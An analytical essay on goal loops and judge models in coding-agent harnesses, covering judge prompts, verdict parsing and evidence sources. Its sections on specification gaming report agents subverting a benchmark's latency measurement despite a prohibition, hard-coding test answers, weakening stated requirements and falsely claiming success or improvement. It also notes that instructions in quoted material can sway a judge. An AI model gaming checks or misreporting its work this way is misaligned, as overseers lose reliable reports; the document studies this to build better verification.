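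An ordinary chat message is a poor way to add a requirement in Hermes, because the agent reads it but the harness doesn't pass it to the judge. If the user types "and keep the old API working" into the chat, that requirement may never reach the judge.

Codex has no separate judge, so this gap doesn't arise, and OpenAI lets users adjust constraints by message during a run. But it seems safer to edit the goal itself when a change affects completion, since a long thread may be summarised and lose details. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* similarly advises users to tighten the goal when progress reports become vague, instead of adding more one-off instructions.

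### Letting a model draft the condition

Users don't have to write all this themselves. OpenAI suggests that they describe the work in plain language, ask Codex to interview them or draft a goal, and tighten the draft before activating it. In Hermes, the `/goal draft` command expands one line into the five fields.

Hermes activates the draft and starts the first turn at once, so the user reviews the contract while the agent is already working to it. The judge model also writes the draft. By default this is the user's main model, so the same model writes the condition, does the work and decides whether the condition is met, and a misreading in the draft could easily go uncorrected. For an expensive run, it is better to ask for the draft in an ordinary message and correct it before setting the goal.

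Trail of Bits engineers add a low-effort step in which they ask Codex to list the ways a model could satisfy its draft goal without doing the full work, then revise the criteria to rule those out. When one engineer asked for a goal to find a critical remote-code-execution bug in a Kubernetes client, the draft excluded findings that assume the attacker already controls local files or credentials, and it required a duplicate check and a minimal proof. The engineers also built a tool that records which lines Codex has read, after noticing that it skipped parts of a codebase it had been told to read in full.

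An agent may weaken even a clear requirement once it starts work. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe a task in which a Python method had to repair failed fields "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted correctly. The agent first considered a design that preserved these fields, but then chose one that could overwrite them. It called this choice "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and failed two of 69 tests. Wang and Zhang also found agents deciding that some cases would never arise, that a weaker version of a requirement was good enough, or that one requirement had to give way to another.

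Their remedy is to send the agent a message, just before it writes code, that purports to come from the project's maintainers. In it, the maintainers say they may revise the task description and ask where the agent has concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. The harness then tells the agent that the description won't change and has it recheck each choice against the description. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long coding tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate from 44.25% to 50.22% over four runs. Splitting the description into requirements and having the model check its output against each one produced no gain. In a single-run test, asking the same question without attributing it to the maintainers also left the pass rate at the baseline.

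A user can ask this question before starting a long goal, then revise the wording wherever the answers show it is too loose. In the Python example, the revision might be "a field that converted correctly keeps its value even if the new data includes that field".

### Meeting the letter and missing the purpose

An agent can also satisfy every written criterion and still deliver something useless. *InferenceBench* (2026) gave agents two hours to speed up a language-model server, and the harness kept restarting them until the time was up. To keep agents from sacrificing accuracy for speed, it also required the server to retain at least 95% of the original model's accuracy on a 500-question test. One submission from GPT-5.3 Codex reported a latency of 6.4 nanoseconds per token because the agent had subverted the measurement, although the prompt explicitly prohibited tampering with the evaluation.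 The submission passed the accuracy test with 122 correct answers, just above the threshold of 121.6. A separate judge agent inspected the runs and their environments and flagged 11 of 180 runs for violations of this kind.

Agents can pass every test they are given with a program whose features don't work together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents visible tests that checked each feature of a program separately, then scored the result on hidden tests that combined the same features. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results couldn't find columns that a join had introduced. A goal of "all tests pass" would have accepted that database. Failures like this were more common than deliberate cheating, such as one agent's C compiler that was a 2,900-line table of stored answers. It passed 97% of the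 visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

MPT Solutions' *Goodhart's Law Just Got a Slash Command* argues that better conditions only move this failure somewhere else. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The post describes a space-shooter game that passed every machine check but consisted only of a triangle, a dot and three pixels of stars. A longer specification with visual checks produced better games, but one passed its check even though its screenshots lacked the on-screen status display, because the test renderer didn't draw text. This second example is weaker than the post suggests, since the display worked in a real browser and the fault was in the check rather than the game.

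The evidence supports a milder version of the argument. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 to 9 points on the SQL task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) also found that measures applied when the model runs reduce such exploits but don't eliminate them. A stop condition seems especially worth including. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), letting agents abort cut cheating from 54% to 9% on an earlier benchmark whose tests contradicted the specification. Those tasks had no honest solution, so the effect is probably smaller for achievable goals, but an agent given an impossible task also has no honest way to finish if its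 goal loop can only end in "done".

Human review has to catch the rest. The loop still saves work, because it removes the repeated instructions to keep going, and work from an ordinary prompt needs review too. MPT Solutions disagrees, arguing that the loop saves nothing if someone must audit every finished goal. Its post makes an exception for goals such as passing tests, where it says the measure and the purpose are the same. *SpecBench* suggests that this is true less often than it seems, since people who ask for passing tests usually want working software.

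### Goals that no condition captures

Some goals have no good completion condition. MPT Solutions includes anything that depends on taste, such as a page that looks good or a game that is fun. A judge model will still return a verdict on such a goal, but the user has no reason to treat that verdict as final. The user can instead specify when the agent should hand the work over. For a game, that could be when it builds, launches and matches the reference images, after which a player judges whether it is fun.

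Open-ended searches have a different problem, because what the agent is looking for may not exist. Trail of Bits treats "no bugs found" as an intermediate result and writes goals that tell the agent to keep searching. That makes sense for a firm whose experts check each finding. But if the code has no such bug, the run can end only by reaching a limit or reporting a false finding, so the goal also needs to let the agent stop and report what it searched.

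Research with a fixed set of claims is easier to handle. OpenAI's example is an attempt to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper on neural networks that learn trading strategies to offset risk. "Reproduce the paper" is a weak goal because it doesn't define what counts as a reproduction. The stronger goal requires Codex to attempt every headline result, verify the outputs and write a report that lists separately the reproduced mechanics, approximate results obtained with newly trained models, exact replays that are impossible, and remaining uncertainty.

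Codex rebuilt the pricing and hedging calculations, matched a reference price and trained new versions of the strategies. It could not replay the original experiments exactly, because the paper doesn't include the random seeds, training paths or saved models. The report could therefore record a "close approximate reproduction" of the claim that the method approximates a known hedge when trading is free, along with the supporting evidence and the missing materials.

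This makes the goal achievable even if some claims can't be reproduced, and a judge can check that every headline claim has an entry with a status and evidence. But an agent could label a difficult claim "blocked" after little effort, so the condition should require it to name the missing material and show what it tried. Someone who knows the field still has to judge whether "close" is a fair description of the match.

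## Designing the judge's prompt and verdict

Even a precise completion condition has to pass through a prompt, a model's reply and a parser before it affects the loop. Any of these can fail without an error message. For example, the harness may cut off part of the condition, or the judge may give the right answer in a form the harness can't read.

### One judge call

When a turn ends in Nous Research's Hermes, the harness sends the judge the goal and about 4 KB of the agent's final reply, and the judge must return one line of JSON. In a third-party copy of the source file *Persistent session goals* (`hermes_cli/goals.py`) from July 2026, the harness also sends the current time and information about any running background processes. It sets the temperature to 0, which makes the model's answers as repeatable as possible, and waits up to 30 seconds for a reply. The instructions call the model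 "a strict judge", define each verdict and tell it to choose "continue" when in doubt.

Claude Code's judge reads the condition and the whole conversation, and Anthropic requires it to reply with a field called `ok`, a reason and, where it applies, a field called `impossible`. In the latency example from the previous section, the verdict after the first improvement might be:

```json
{"ok": false, "reason": "p95 latency is 135 ms against a target of 120 ms, and the correctness suite has not run since the last edit."}
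```

Claude Code reads `false`, keeps the goal active and gives the reason to the agent as its next instruction. The agent can then work on saving the remaining 15 ms and running a test suite. In Hermes's format, the first field would be `"verdict": "continue"` and the reason could stay the same.

### What reaches the judge

The July version of Hermes cuts the goal to 2,000 characters, the completion contract to 2,500 and the agent's reply to 4,000, dropping the end of each. For the reply, this contradicts the documentation, which says the judge sees the last 4 KB. Agents often put test results at the bottom of a long report, so the judge may miss them. Nous Research may have changed the code since July, and anyone running Hermes can check by having the agent write a 5,000-character reply with the decisive evidence in its last line.

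The other two limits can give the agent and the judge different versions of the goal. The continuation prompt contains the full text, so the agent may follow a requirement that is missing from the judge's prompt. If the goal has a contract, Hermes adds any subgoals to the end of it before truncating it, so the criteria a user added during the run are cut first, followed by the stop condition. It would be safer to reject an overlong goal when the user sets it.

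Judges that read the conversation mostly avoid this problem. In OpenHands' *Goal Completion Loop*, the judge reads the whole transcript except the agent's system prompt, which is left out to save tokens. Strands Agents gives its built-in judge both the response under review and the agent's full message history.

A cheaper option is to add a few facts from the harness's own records, which takes no extra model call. Agentica's *Standing Goal Loop (/goal)*, the documentation of a Chinese open-source agent framework, describes a judge that also sees the name of each tool the agent called in the turn and whether the call failed. This helps the judge distinguish a claim backed by five successful tool calls from one backed by none. The judge still doesn't see what the tools returned, and the next section covers ways of giving it that evidence.

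### What the prompt accepts as proof

When a goal has no contract or subgoals, Hermes's continuation prompt asks the agent to "state so explicitly" if it believes the goal is complete, and the judge's instructions tell it to accept that statement. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished will therefore pass the check. The judge can still catch an agent that admits work remains, as in the four-file example, but it adds little protection against a confident false claim.

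The rule gets stricter when the user adds a subgoal. In the July version, the judge must then find specific evidence in the reply for every numbered criterion, such as a line of output or a file excerpt, and must not accept phrases like "all requirements met". Users probably don't expect even one trivial subgoal to raise the standard of proof for the added criteria. Agentica copied the evidence requirement from Hermes.

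If the goal has a contract, the judge gets a different prompt, without the rule about evidence for each subgoal. The subgoals appear in the contract, which is labeled the authoritative definition of done, but the decision rules below it cover only verification and constraints. A user who has both a contract and subgoals can write the request for proof into each subgoal, for example "add a regression test and show it passing".

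Hermes also pastes the agent's reply into the judge's prompt with only a heading above it. If the reply quotes a log or a web page that contains instructions, nothing marks where the quoted material ends and the judge's own rules resume. Clear delimiters and an instruction to treat the reply as evidence are easy to add, although a judge may still follow instructions in the quoted text.

The order of the output fields is also a trade-off. Hermes's output format puts the verdict before the reason, so a model without hidden reasoning must decide before writing anything about the evidence. Putting the reason first lets it do some reasoning before it decides, but a reply that is cut short then loses the verdict instead of the explanation.

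### Turning the reason into guidance

Most of these products pass the judge's explanation to the agent. In OpenHands, a field called `missing` describes what remains and goes into the next message. Mastra injects feedback after each evaluation. Strands Agents does the same on a retry, but a custom check can return a bare `False`, and then the agent learns only that it failed.

In the July version of Hermes, the agent never sees the judge's reason for its verdict on an ordinary `/goal`. The user sees the reason beside the turn counter, while the agent gets the goal again and an instruction to take the next concrete step. If the judge decides the agent should continue because it fixed a bug but showed no test output, the agent may guess that it should run the tests, or it may repeat that the job is complete and use another turn to get the same verdict.

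Hermes handles this better on its task board, where a separate worker process runs each task and the continuation prompt includes the judge's reason. If the judge classifies the work as done but the task is still open, the harness prompts the worker to complete the task or mark it as blocked, with a reason.

In most loops, it seems better to pass the judge's reason on to the agent than to leave it out. The critics in the second section improved the work by reporting specific faults. The reason can send the agent in the wrong direction if the judge has misunderstood the goal, and a judge that has seen only part of a reply may request evidence that was in the missing part. However, the agent can answer a mistaken objection by printing the evidence again. The reason should name the missing fact, such as "no correctness results since the last edit", and avoid prescribing a fix, such as "improve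 the caching layer", because the judge may never have seen the software.

### How many verdicts a loop needs

A yes-or-no answer is enough to decide whether to start another turn. It isn't enough to handle a goal that the agent cannot reach.

| Product | Judge's verdict | If the goal is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Mastra | 1 or 0 | Continues to the run limit, 50 by default, then pauses |
| Strands Agents | Passed or failed, with optional feedback | Continues indefinitely unless the developer sets a limit |
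| OpenHands | Complete or not, a score and what is missing | Continues for ten rounds by default, then ends as "capped" |
| Agentica | Done or not done | Continues to the turn limit, 100 by default, unless the agent pauses the goal itself |
| Claude Code | Met, not yet met or impossible | Clears the goal and records a failure |
| Hermes | Done, continue, blocked or wait | Pauses the goal and shows the reason |

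The last column assumes that the judge correctly keeps answering "no". Agentica's agent can pause a goal with a tool that changes the goal's status. It can also use this tool to mark the goal complete without consulting the judge. The tool is on by default, so a developer who wants an independent decision has to switch it off.

OpenHands's score is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the objective is provably complete. The loop uses the separate `complete` field to decide whether to stop. The score is useful for displaying progress, but before using a threshold such as 0.9 to stop the loop, a developer should check how often work with that score is actually finished.

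Hermes's "wait" verdict covers work that is running by itself, such as a build, and a later section explains it.

#### Why "impossible" needs its own value

The July version of Hermes had no "blocked" verdict. Its prompt instructed the judge to return "done" if the agent explained that the goal was unachievable, that it was blocked or that it needed the user's input. This correctly stopped the loop, but the harness then stored the status "done" and printed "Goal achieved" before the agent's explanation of why it had not achieved the goal. A script that checked only the status would wrongly treat the goal as achieved, though a person reading the whole line would notice the error.

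Careful users ran into the same fault, because the contract prompt applied the rule to the user's own stop condition. In one of Nous Research's examples, the user asks the agent to migrate a login system but to stop if this requires a database schema migration. If the agent had correctly stopped for this reason, the July version would have recorded success.

The current version returns "blocked" for these cases and pauses the goal. The user can rewrite the goal or override the judge with `/goal resume`. Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)* describes a related command that wakes the agent repeatedly. That loop also pauses, and gives the reason, if the judge decides that the stopping condition can't be met.

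Claude Code's "impossible" verdict is narrower than Hermes's "blocked". Anthropic defines "impossible" as a judgement that the condition can never be satisfied, whereas "blocked" also covers work that is out of scope or needs something from the user. If the password for a test server has expired, for example, Hermes's judge should return "blocked". Claude Code's judge, if it follows the definition literally, should return "not yet met", because the user could supply a new password. The agent then gets more turns, in which it can do little except repeat its request. After several turns without a tool call, Claude Code stops the agent but keeps the goal set.

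The two products also differ in how the user recovers from a wrong verdict. If Hermes's judge stops work too early, the user resumes the goal. If Claude Code's judge wrongly rules a goal impossible, the user has to set it again. Either fix is easy for someone at the keyboard, but in an overnight run either mistake means no more work gets done that night.

Clearing the goal makes sense when its condition contradicts itself, because nobody should resume it unchanged. Pausing is better when granting one missing permission would let the work continue. A harness that starts other jobs automatically should record these as separate verdicts, because a contradictory goal has to be replaced, while a paused one only needs someone to answer the permission request.

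An extra verdict also gives the agent an easier way to stop without meeting the goal. A judge without tools can't check the agent's claim that a server is unreachable or that a library can't do what the user wants. It seems sensible to accept "blocked" only if the reply names the obstacle, shows the error and describes what the agent tried. Hermes's July prompt requires only that the reply explain the block.

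Developers who replace Claude Code's standard judge can lose the "impossible" verdict without noticing. Anthropic offers an experimental hook that runs a reviewer with tools, but this reviewer can return only `ok` and a reason. If it finds that a condition is impossible, it has to block the stop and send the agent back to work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code overrides a stop hook after it has blocked eight times in a row without progress. This limits the wasted work but doesn't record that the condition was impossible.

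### When the harness cannot read the verdict

Even a correct verdict can break the loop if the judge adds a sentence before the JSON. Hermes's parser removes Markdown code block markers and tries to read the whole reply as JSON. If that fails, it looks for the first JSON object in the reply.

The July version of this last step ends the object at the first closing brace, so it can reject a valid verdict. If a judge writes an introductory sentence and then gives the reason "`main() {}` is still empty", the parser stops at the brace inside the reason and finds invalid JSON. The same verdict without the introduction would have worked. Judges of coding agents quote code fairly often, so this case is worth testing.

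Wrong types are more dangerous, because a parser that doesn't check types may accept them. In Python, any non-empty string counts as true, including `"false"`, so a harness that converts the field directly to a Boolean would read `{"done": "false"}` as a finished goal. Hermes and Agentica handle strings separately and accept variants such as `"yes"`.

A reply can also be valid JSON but use the wrong word for the verdict. If a judge writes `"verdict": "complete"` instead of "done", the July parser in Hermes converts the unknown word to "continue" and treats the reply as readable. The goal then runs until its turn limit, even though each reason shown on the screen describes the work as finished. A reply with neither of the expected fields has the same effect. An unknown verdict should count as a parsing failure, because in both cases the harness has failed to read the judge's decision.

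#### Reasoning models that run out of tokens

Some judge models produce hidden reasoning before their visible answer, and both count towards the same output limit. Hermes originally allowed 200 tokens, which is plenty for one line of JSON but not for the reasoning that may precede it. A comment in the July source gives an example of what the harness received:

`{"done": true, "reason": "The agent successfully`

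The judge had decided that the goal was met, but the harness couldn't parse the truncated reply and recorded "continue". Nous Research raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, which, according to the comment, was enough for every model the team had tested. Agentica recommends at least that many tokens for a reasoning judge.

With the higher limit of 4,096 tokens, a slow model that reasons at length may reach the 30-second timeout before it finishes, since using every token in that time would require about 137 tokens per second. The July version treats a timeout as a connection error, not an unreadable reply. Raising the timeout along with the token limit, or lowering the judge's reasoning effort, would make timeouts less likely.

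Most model services report why a reply ended, which makes this fault easy to identify. Hermes contributor teknium1 used that signal in a change to the main agent to detect replies that had hit the length limit and contained only reasoning. Before the change, Hermes could retry such a reply three times, taking about 30 seconds to hit the same limit again. The July judge code doesn't make this check, so a capable model with too low a length limit looks the same as a model that can't follow the format.

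#### Three failures in a row

Hermes pauses the goal after three consecutive unreadable verdicts and advises the user to choose another judge model. Agentica does the same and records the reason as `judge-broken`. The July source confirms the threshold in Hermes and explains that without it, a judge that kept returning prose or nothing would use up the entire turn budget. OpenHands treats an unreadable reply as incomplete, and its runs can end only as "complete" or "capped", so a run whose judge never produces valid JSON ends as "capped", the same as one whose agent never finishes.

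Three seems a reasonable number, but the harness doesn't need to run three agent turns to reach it. It could immediately ask the judge again, with the parsing error included, and start a new agent turn only if the second reply is also unreadable. A judge call takes seconds, while an agent turn can take many minutes and change files.

Function calling prevents some of these failures. The judge fills in the arguments of a predefined function instead of writing JSON as free text. LangWatch's *How Judging Works* describes this approach in a tool for testing agents, where the judge either continues the simulation or ends it with a verdict on each criterion. Function calling gets rid of introductory sentences and makes wrong field names much less likely, but a reasoning model can still run out of tokens before it makes the call.

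### When the judge cannot be reached

If a network fault, an expired key or a missing configuration prevents the judge from returning a verdict, Hermes lets the agent keep working. Nous Research calls this fail-open, meaning that the work goes ahead. For completion, the rule is fail-closed, because a broken judge can never mark a goal as done. OpenHands applies the same rule to unreadable replies and calls it conservative parsing.

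A sensible design treats the goal as unmet when the judge fails. The agent then either continues or pauses, depending on the expense or harm another turn could cause.

Continuing is right when the fault will probably pass, the agent still has plenty to do and its work is easy to undo. If the judge is unreachable for one minute at 11 p.m. during an overnight migration on a separate branch, pausing at the first error leaves the agent idle all night. If the harness continues instead, it misses one verdict and gets the next after the following turn.

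Pausing is right when turns are expensive, when the agent can send messages, spend money or change a live system, or when the fault won't go away by itself. For example, if the judge's key has expired and the work is finished on turn 3, the agent still gets 17 more turns under Hermes's default budget and may make unnecessary changes.

The pause after three unreadable verdicts doesn't help here. In the July version, connection errors reset the counter, so a judge that alternates between prose and timeouts never triggers the pause. A missing judge doesn't trigger it either. *Tests for hermes_cli/goals.py* includes a case that requires "continue" when no judge client is available.

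A better default for most unattended loops would combine the two policies. The harness could retry a failed call a few times with increasing delays, let the agent take one or two more turns if the judge is still unavailable, and then pause with a message that identifies the fault. The harness should pause the goal immediately for an authentication error or a missing model, because another turn won't fix either. If the agent acts on live systems, the harness should not allow any unjudged turns.

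### Judge model and cost per turn

The cost of a judge call depends mainly on the length of its prompt. Hermes limits every long part of the prompt except the list of background processes. At about four characters per token, the goal, contract, reply and instructions total at most roughly 3,000 input tokens per call, or 60,000 over 20 turns. A reasoning model can also produce up to 4,096 output tokens per verdict, about 20 times the usual 200, so a judge with a low price per token may still be expensive if it reasons at length.

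The input to Claude Code's judge grows with every turn. If each turn adds $k$ tokens and the harness summarises nothing, the judge reads a total of

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens over $n$ turns. With 5,000 tokens per turn and 20 turns, that makes 1.05 million, more than 17 times Hermes's maximum. Anthropic can still plausibly call the cost negligible, because the main model reads the conversation again after each tool call. In a turn with 30 calls, it does so about 30 times, and the judge reads it once at a lower price. The judge's share is larger when turns are short, or when the user has chosen an expensive judge.

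Agentica claims that moving side tasks, such as judging, summarising and memory, to a cheaper model cuts costs by a factor of 5 to 10. It gives no measurements, and the figure probably applies only to those tasks, not the whole bill.

A model's price doesn't reliably predict whether it can serve as the judge. The July source code of Hermes lists deepseek-v4-flash as a small model that can't follow the required JSON format, while Agentica uses the same model as the judge in its main example. The two harnesses have different prompts and settings, so the model may fail in one and work in the other. At almost no cost, a developer can test a model before choosing it by running a few dozen saved replies through the actual prompt and parser and counting the unreadable verdicts.

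The same replies can show whether the verdicts are stable. *Writing judges*, the documentation for agent-exam, another testing tool, advises developers to tighten the criterion rather than switch to a stronger model if the verdict changes between repeated attempts. That seems right as a first step, because a stronger judge may settle on one reading of an ambiguous goal, and that reading may not be the user's. If the verdict still varies when the criterion is clear, the model is the more likely cause.

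### What a conservative prompt gives up

Nous Research tells its judge to continue when in doubt. This is sensible because the judge could end an unfinished goal by mistake after any turn, and the risk accumulates over the run. If the judge makes this mistake with probability $a$ each time, and the errors are independent, the chance of stopping early during $n$ unfinished turns is $1-(1-a)^n$. Over ten unfinished turns, a 2% error rate gives an 18% chance of stopping early, and a 0.5% rate gives about 5%.

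A mistaken "continue" can use up the agent's entire remaining turn budget, because the judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. An agent with nothing left to do tends to give the same report again, and a judge at temperature 0 will probably reject it again for the same reason. Finished work is therefore often either accepted immediately or rejected until the budget runs out. If verdicts were independent, a judge that wrongly rejected finished work 20% of the time would add an average of only a quarter of a turn.

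A conservative prompt needs a way to resolve repeated rejections. The simplest is to pass the judge's reason to the agent, which can then, for example, print a missing test result. If the judge gives the same reason twice and the agent has changed nothing in between, the harness could ask a second model or pause for the user.

A judge can be conservative about doubtful cases without requiring proof. With Hermes's prompt for a bare goal, the judge makes the agent keep working after any ambiguous reply but accepts a false claim of success if it is stated confidently. For unattended work, requiring evidence for each criterion probably helps more than telling the judge to be strict, because the judge then has something to check besides the agent's confidence.

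## Giving the judge evidence beyond the agent's own account

Asking for evidence helps only if the judge can see it. A judge that reads only the conversation, like Claude Code's, depends on the agent to print the evidence there. If the agent runs the tests and then edits another file, the conversation still contains the old result, which may be out of date. The judge may detect the edit and request a new run, but it can't run the tests itself.

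### The summary, the record and the state

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The downloads folder held a complete copy of the events, but the calendar's own store contained only eight. An agent in this position could sincerely report success, and its last command might well have finished without an error. A judge could detect the six missing events only by checking the store.

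A judge can draw on three sources of evidence. The weakest is the agent's summary, which may be confident but wrong. The record of tool calls and outputs is better because the harness writes it, but the agent still chooses which commands to run, and a command can report success without having the intended effect. The current state of files, databases and services shows the result but not how the agent reached it. Hermes's judge receives mainly the summary, and the judges in Claude Code and OpenHands also receive the record, but none of them reads the current state.

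*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a rule for checking agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its harness labels evidence as "asserted" if it records what the agent claimed or intended, and as "attested" if it shows the actual state of the task. A file read after the edit is attested, while the agent's closing message and a screenshot taken just before a click are asserted. The verifier can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but can never conclude from it alone that a requirement is met.

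Even attested evidence may not show whether the agent met the goal. A screenshot of edited text proves that the text is on the screen, but not that the agent saved it. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists cases where judges accepted failures because the final screen resembled the right one, and others where they missed successes because a setting had changed without any visible sign.

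*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a verifier that collected its own evidence. An agent claimed to have switched on "Do Not Disturb" on an Ubuntu desktop. The agent's screenshots were inconclusive, so the verifier looked at the current screen, saw a notification, and ran several shell commands, which confirmed that the agent had failed.

### Reading the record more carefully

An easier remedy would be to make the judge read the existing record more critically. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested this on customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. Five judge models had to distinguish real successes from false ones, where the agent claimed success but the database showed otherwise. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5.

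No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65. Removing everything the agent had written, which left only the user's requests and the tool outputs, gave at best 0.605. Adding a checklist or the full task specification didn't help much either. The judges seemed to follow the agent's tone. Among conversations where the agent had failed, three of the judges rated those with phrases like "successfully" as 0.27–0.36 more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those in which the agent admitted failure.

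All five judges date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better. A simple word-frequency classifier scored about 0.83 on unseen tasks, which suggests the judges missed usable signals in the conversations. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. A team could use it to choose which finished runs to review, but shouldn't use it to decide when a goal ends.

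### When the evidence never enters the conversation

A better judge can't tell whether a goal is met if the conversation doesn't contain the evidence. Park and Choi (2026) built an experiment around a goal of this kind in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* An agent had to increase sign-ups for a small web app by editing its landing page, sign-up steps and marketing copy. An evaluator accepted or rejected each change, and the harness rolled back the rejected ones. The evaluator judged whether a change was progress rather than whether the goal was met, but it also had to decide what to believe.

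The true result came from a simulated population of visitors. The simulator calculated sign-ups from four properties of the pages: whether they had a clear call to action, their size, the number of sign-up steps and the length of the copy. It reused the same random numbers throughout a run so that chance could not make an improvement look like a loss. The agent and the simulator ran on separate networks. Before every run, Park and Choi confirmed that the agent could not fetch a secret string from the simulator. They also searched the agent's output for that string after every cycle and never found it.

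They compared three evaluators:

- **Self-report.** The harness accepted a change if the agent had edited files and explained why the edit would help.
- **A text-reading judge.** A stronger model than the agent received the agent's summary, the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject by default and warned that decorative edits could make the page heavier and reduce sign-ups.
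- **Measurement.** The harness queried the simulator and accepted only changes that increased sign-ups.

Each of the three evaluators governed three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but 56% of its changes brought no measured gain. The app started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| Evaluator | Share of accepted changes without a gain | Share of real improvements rejected | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
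|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Text-reading judge | 44% | 38% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measurement | 0% by definition | 0% by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In one self-report run, the agent logged six changes as improvements, although the last three reduced sign-ups. It first removed two sign-up steps, then rewrote the landing page and dropped a verification step, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 47, 95 and then 104. It then added social proof, an email field and a customer quote. Each sounded like standard marketing advice, but each lowered sign-ups, which ended at 91.

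The text-reading judge was more selective but still made mistakes. Its percentages mean that four of the nine changes it accepted were harmful, and that it rejected three of the eight real improvements. It approved a styled banner with a list of benefits as a clean change, but sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites because it suspected broken links, although they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups.

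The judge's third wrong rejection is more debatable. The agent had removed the email verification step, and the judge objected that this would only inflate the number of unverified sign-ups. Many businesses would agree. The experiment scored the judge as wrong because the simulator counted seven more sign-ups, but an evaluator that relies on a narrow measure like this one will accept any change that raises it.

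#### Was the judge bound to lose?

The judge had no information about how the simulator weighted page size against a customer quote, so the design partly guaranteed that the judge would fail. Park and Choi respond that real websites have the same problem. They cite reports of companies' tests on users, in which about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible either failed to improve the intended measure or made it worse.

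A second task, on which the judge could be expected to succeed, provides a better answer. The pages had to meet five visible requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of copy. The same judge made no errors, while relying on the agent's self-report still led to useless changes being accepted half the time. In an earlier version, the harness truncated the judge's input, and 17% of the changes the judge accepted were useless. That rate fell to zero once the judge received the complete files, the changes and its earlier verdicts. For goals like this one, a judge that reads text is enough if it receives the whole text.

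Park and Choi also checked whether measurement helped only because the agent received the sign-up figures as feedback. In three further runs, the agent learned only whether the harness had accepted its change. Final sign-ups averaged 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full figures, and the results of the two sets of runs overlapped. Withholding the figures may be the better default in long runs, because an agent that sees exact numbers every time could gradually learn how the measure works and exploit it.

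This was a pilot with one agent model, one judge model and three runs per evaluator. The size of the gap depends on the simulator's weights, and Park and Choi claim only that the gap exists and its direction. They also changed their main error measure after drafting the registered plan. The draft counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and by that count all three evaluators score zero, because every useless change accepted on the sign-up task did harm. The new definition makes more sense, but changing it after the plan was drafted makes the result exploratory.

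The idea came from a real deployment, which Park and Choi present only as motivation. For about six weeks and 61 cycles, a consumer web service ran an agent loop that judged its own work. The loop accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. After an external verifier began checking real outcomes, the agent switched from writing analysis to releasing changes in the next cycles. However, the old loop had rewarded new analysis, so a bad completion condition may explain the stagnation just as well as the judge's lack of outside evidence.

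### A finish check that never reads the agent's account

StateAct, the Salesforce harness from the calendar example, gives the judge direct access to the result. The agent may declare a task finished only after at least three other steps. When it does, the harness starts a separate check with a fresh context. The checker receives the user's instruction word for word and can inspect the machine through a shell, file reads and queries to web pages. It doesn't receive the agent's messages, plans or reasons for finishing, or any expected values. The harness also stops the checker from making changes with the file editor, but a shell can change files too, so anyone copying this design should restrict both.

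The checker has to find the deliverable itself. It must reject evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created, so it doesn't accept a complete copy in the wrong folder. If it finds a gap, the harness sends the agent back to fix it, up to three times.

Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to test the check on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long desktop tasks. The table compares the checker's final verdicts with the benchmark's scoring.

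| Final verdict | Fully correct results | Imperfect results |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 28 | 68 |
| Rejected | 1 | 8 |
| Agent never declared the task finished | 0 | 3 |

A rejection was therefore almost always right, but the checker accepted 68 of the 76 imperfect results it saw. Some of these were nearly correct and counted as imperfect only because the benchmark requires every detail to be right. Still, a false-accept rate of 89% is far too high for a loop whose results nobody reviews.

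The check works best on structural faults, such as a missing file, an unsaved edit or an incomplete import. It is much weaker on wrong values. If the agent misreads an instruction and calculates the wrong total, a checker that reads the same source in the same way will probably get the same total. The check does sometimes catch wrong values, as in one task where it recalculated the status of 40 sales leads and found that the agent had taken one from an outdated record. The evidence on separate critics suggests that a different model might catch more of these errors, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

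The harness sent 28 tasks back at least once, and six of them ended fully correct. Overall, the agent completed 26.9% of the tasks with the check and 23.1% without it. This difference of four tasks could be chance, so the accuracy of the check's rejections is stronger evidence for the check than this comparison.

### What only the record can show

Hiding the agent's whole history from the checker also hides evidence that the final state doesn't contain. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a personal assistant to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. A judge can use the saved data to check whether the savings goal is $20,000. To check the Amazon total, it needs both the saved report and the record of the agent's actions, because the report lists $1,147 but the account lookup in the record returned $1,832.48.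 Only the record shows whether the agent looked at the Chase account before it reported the total.

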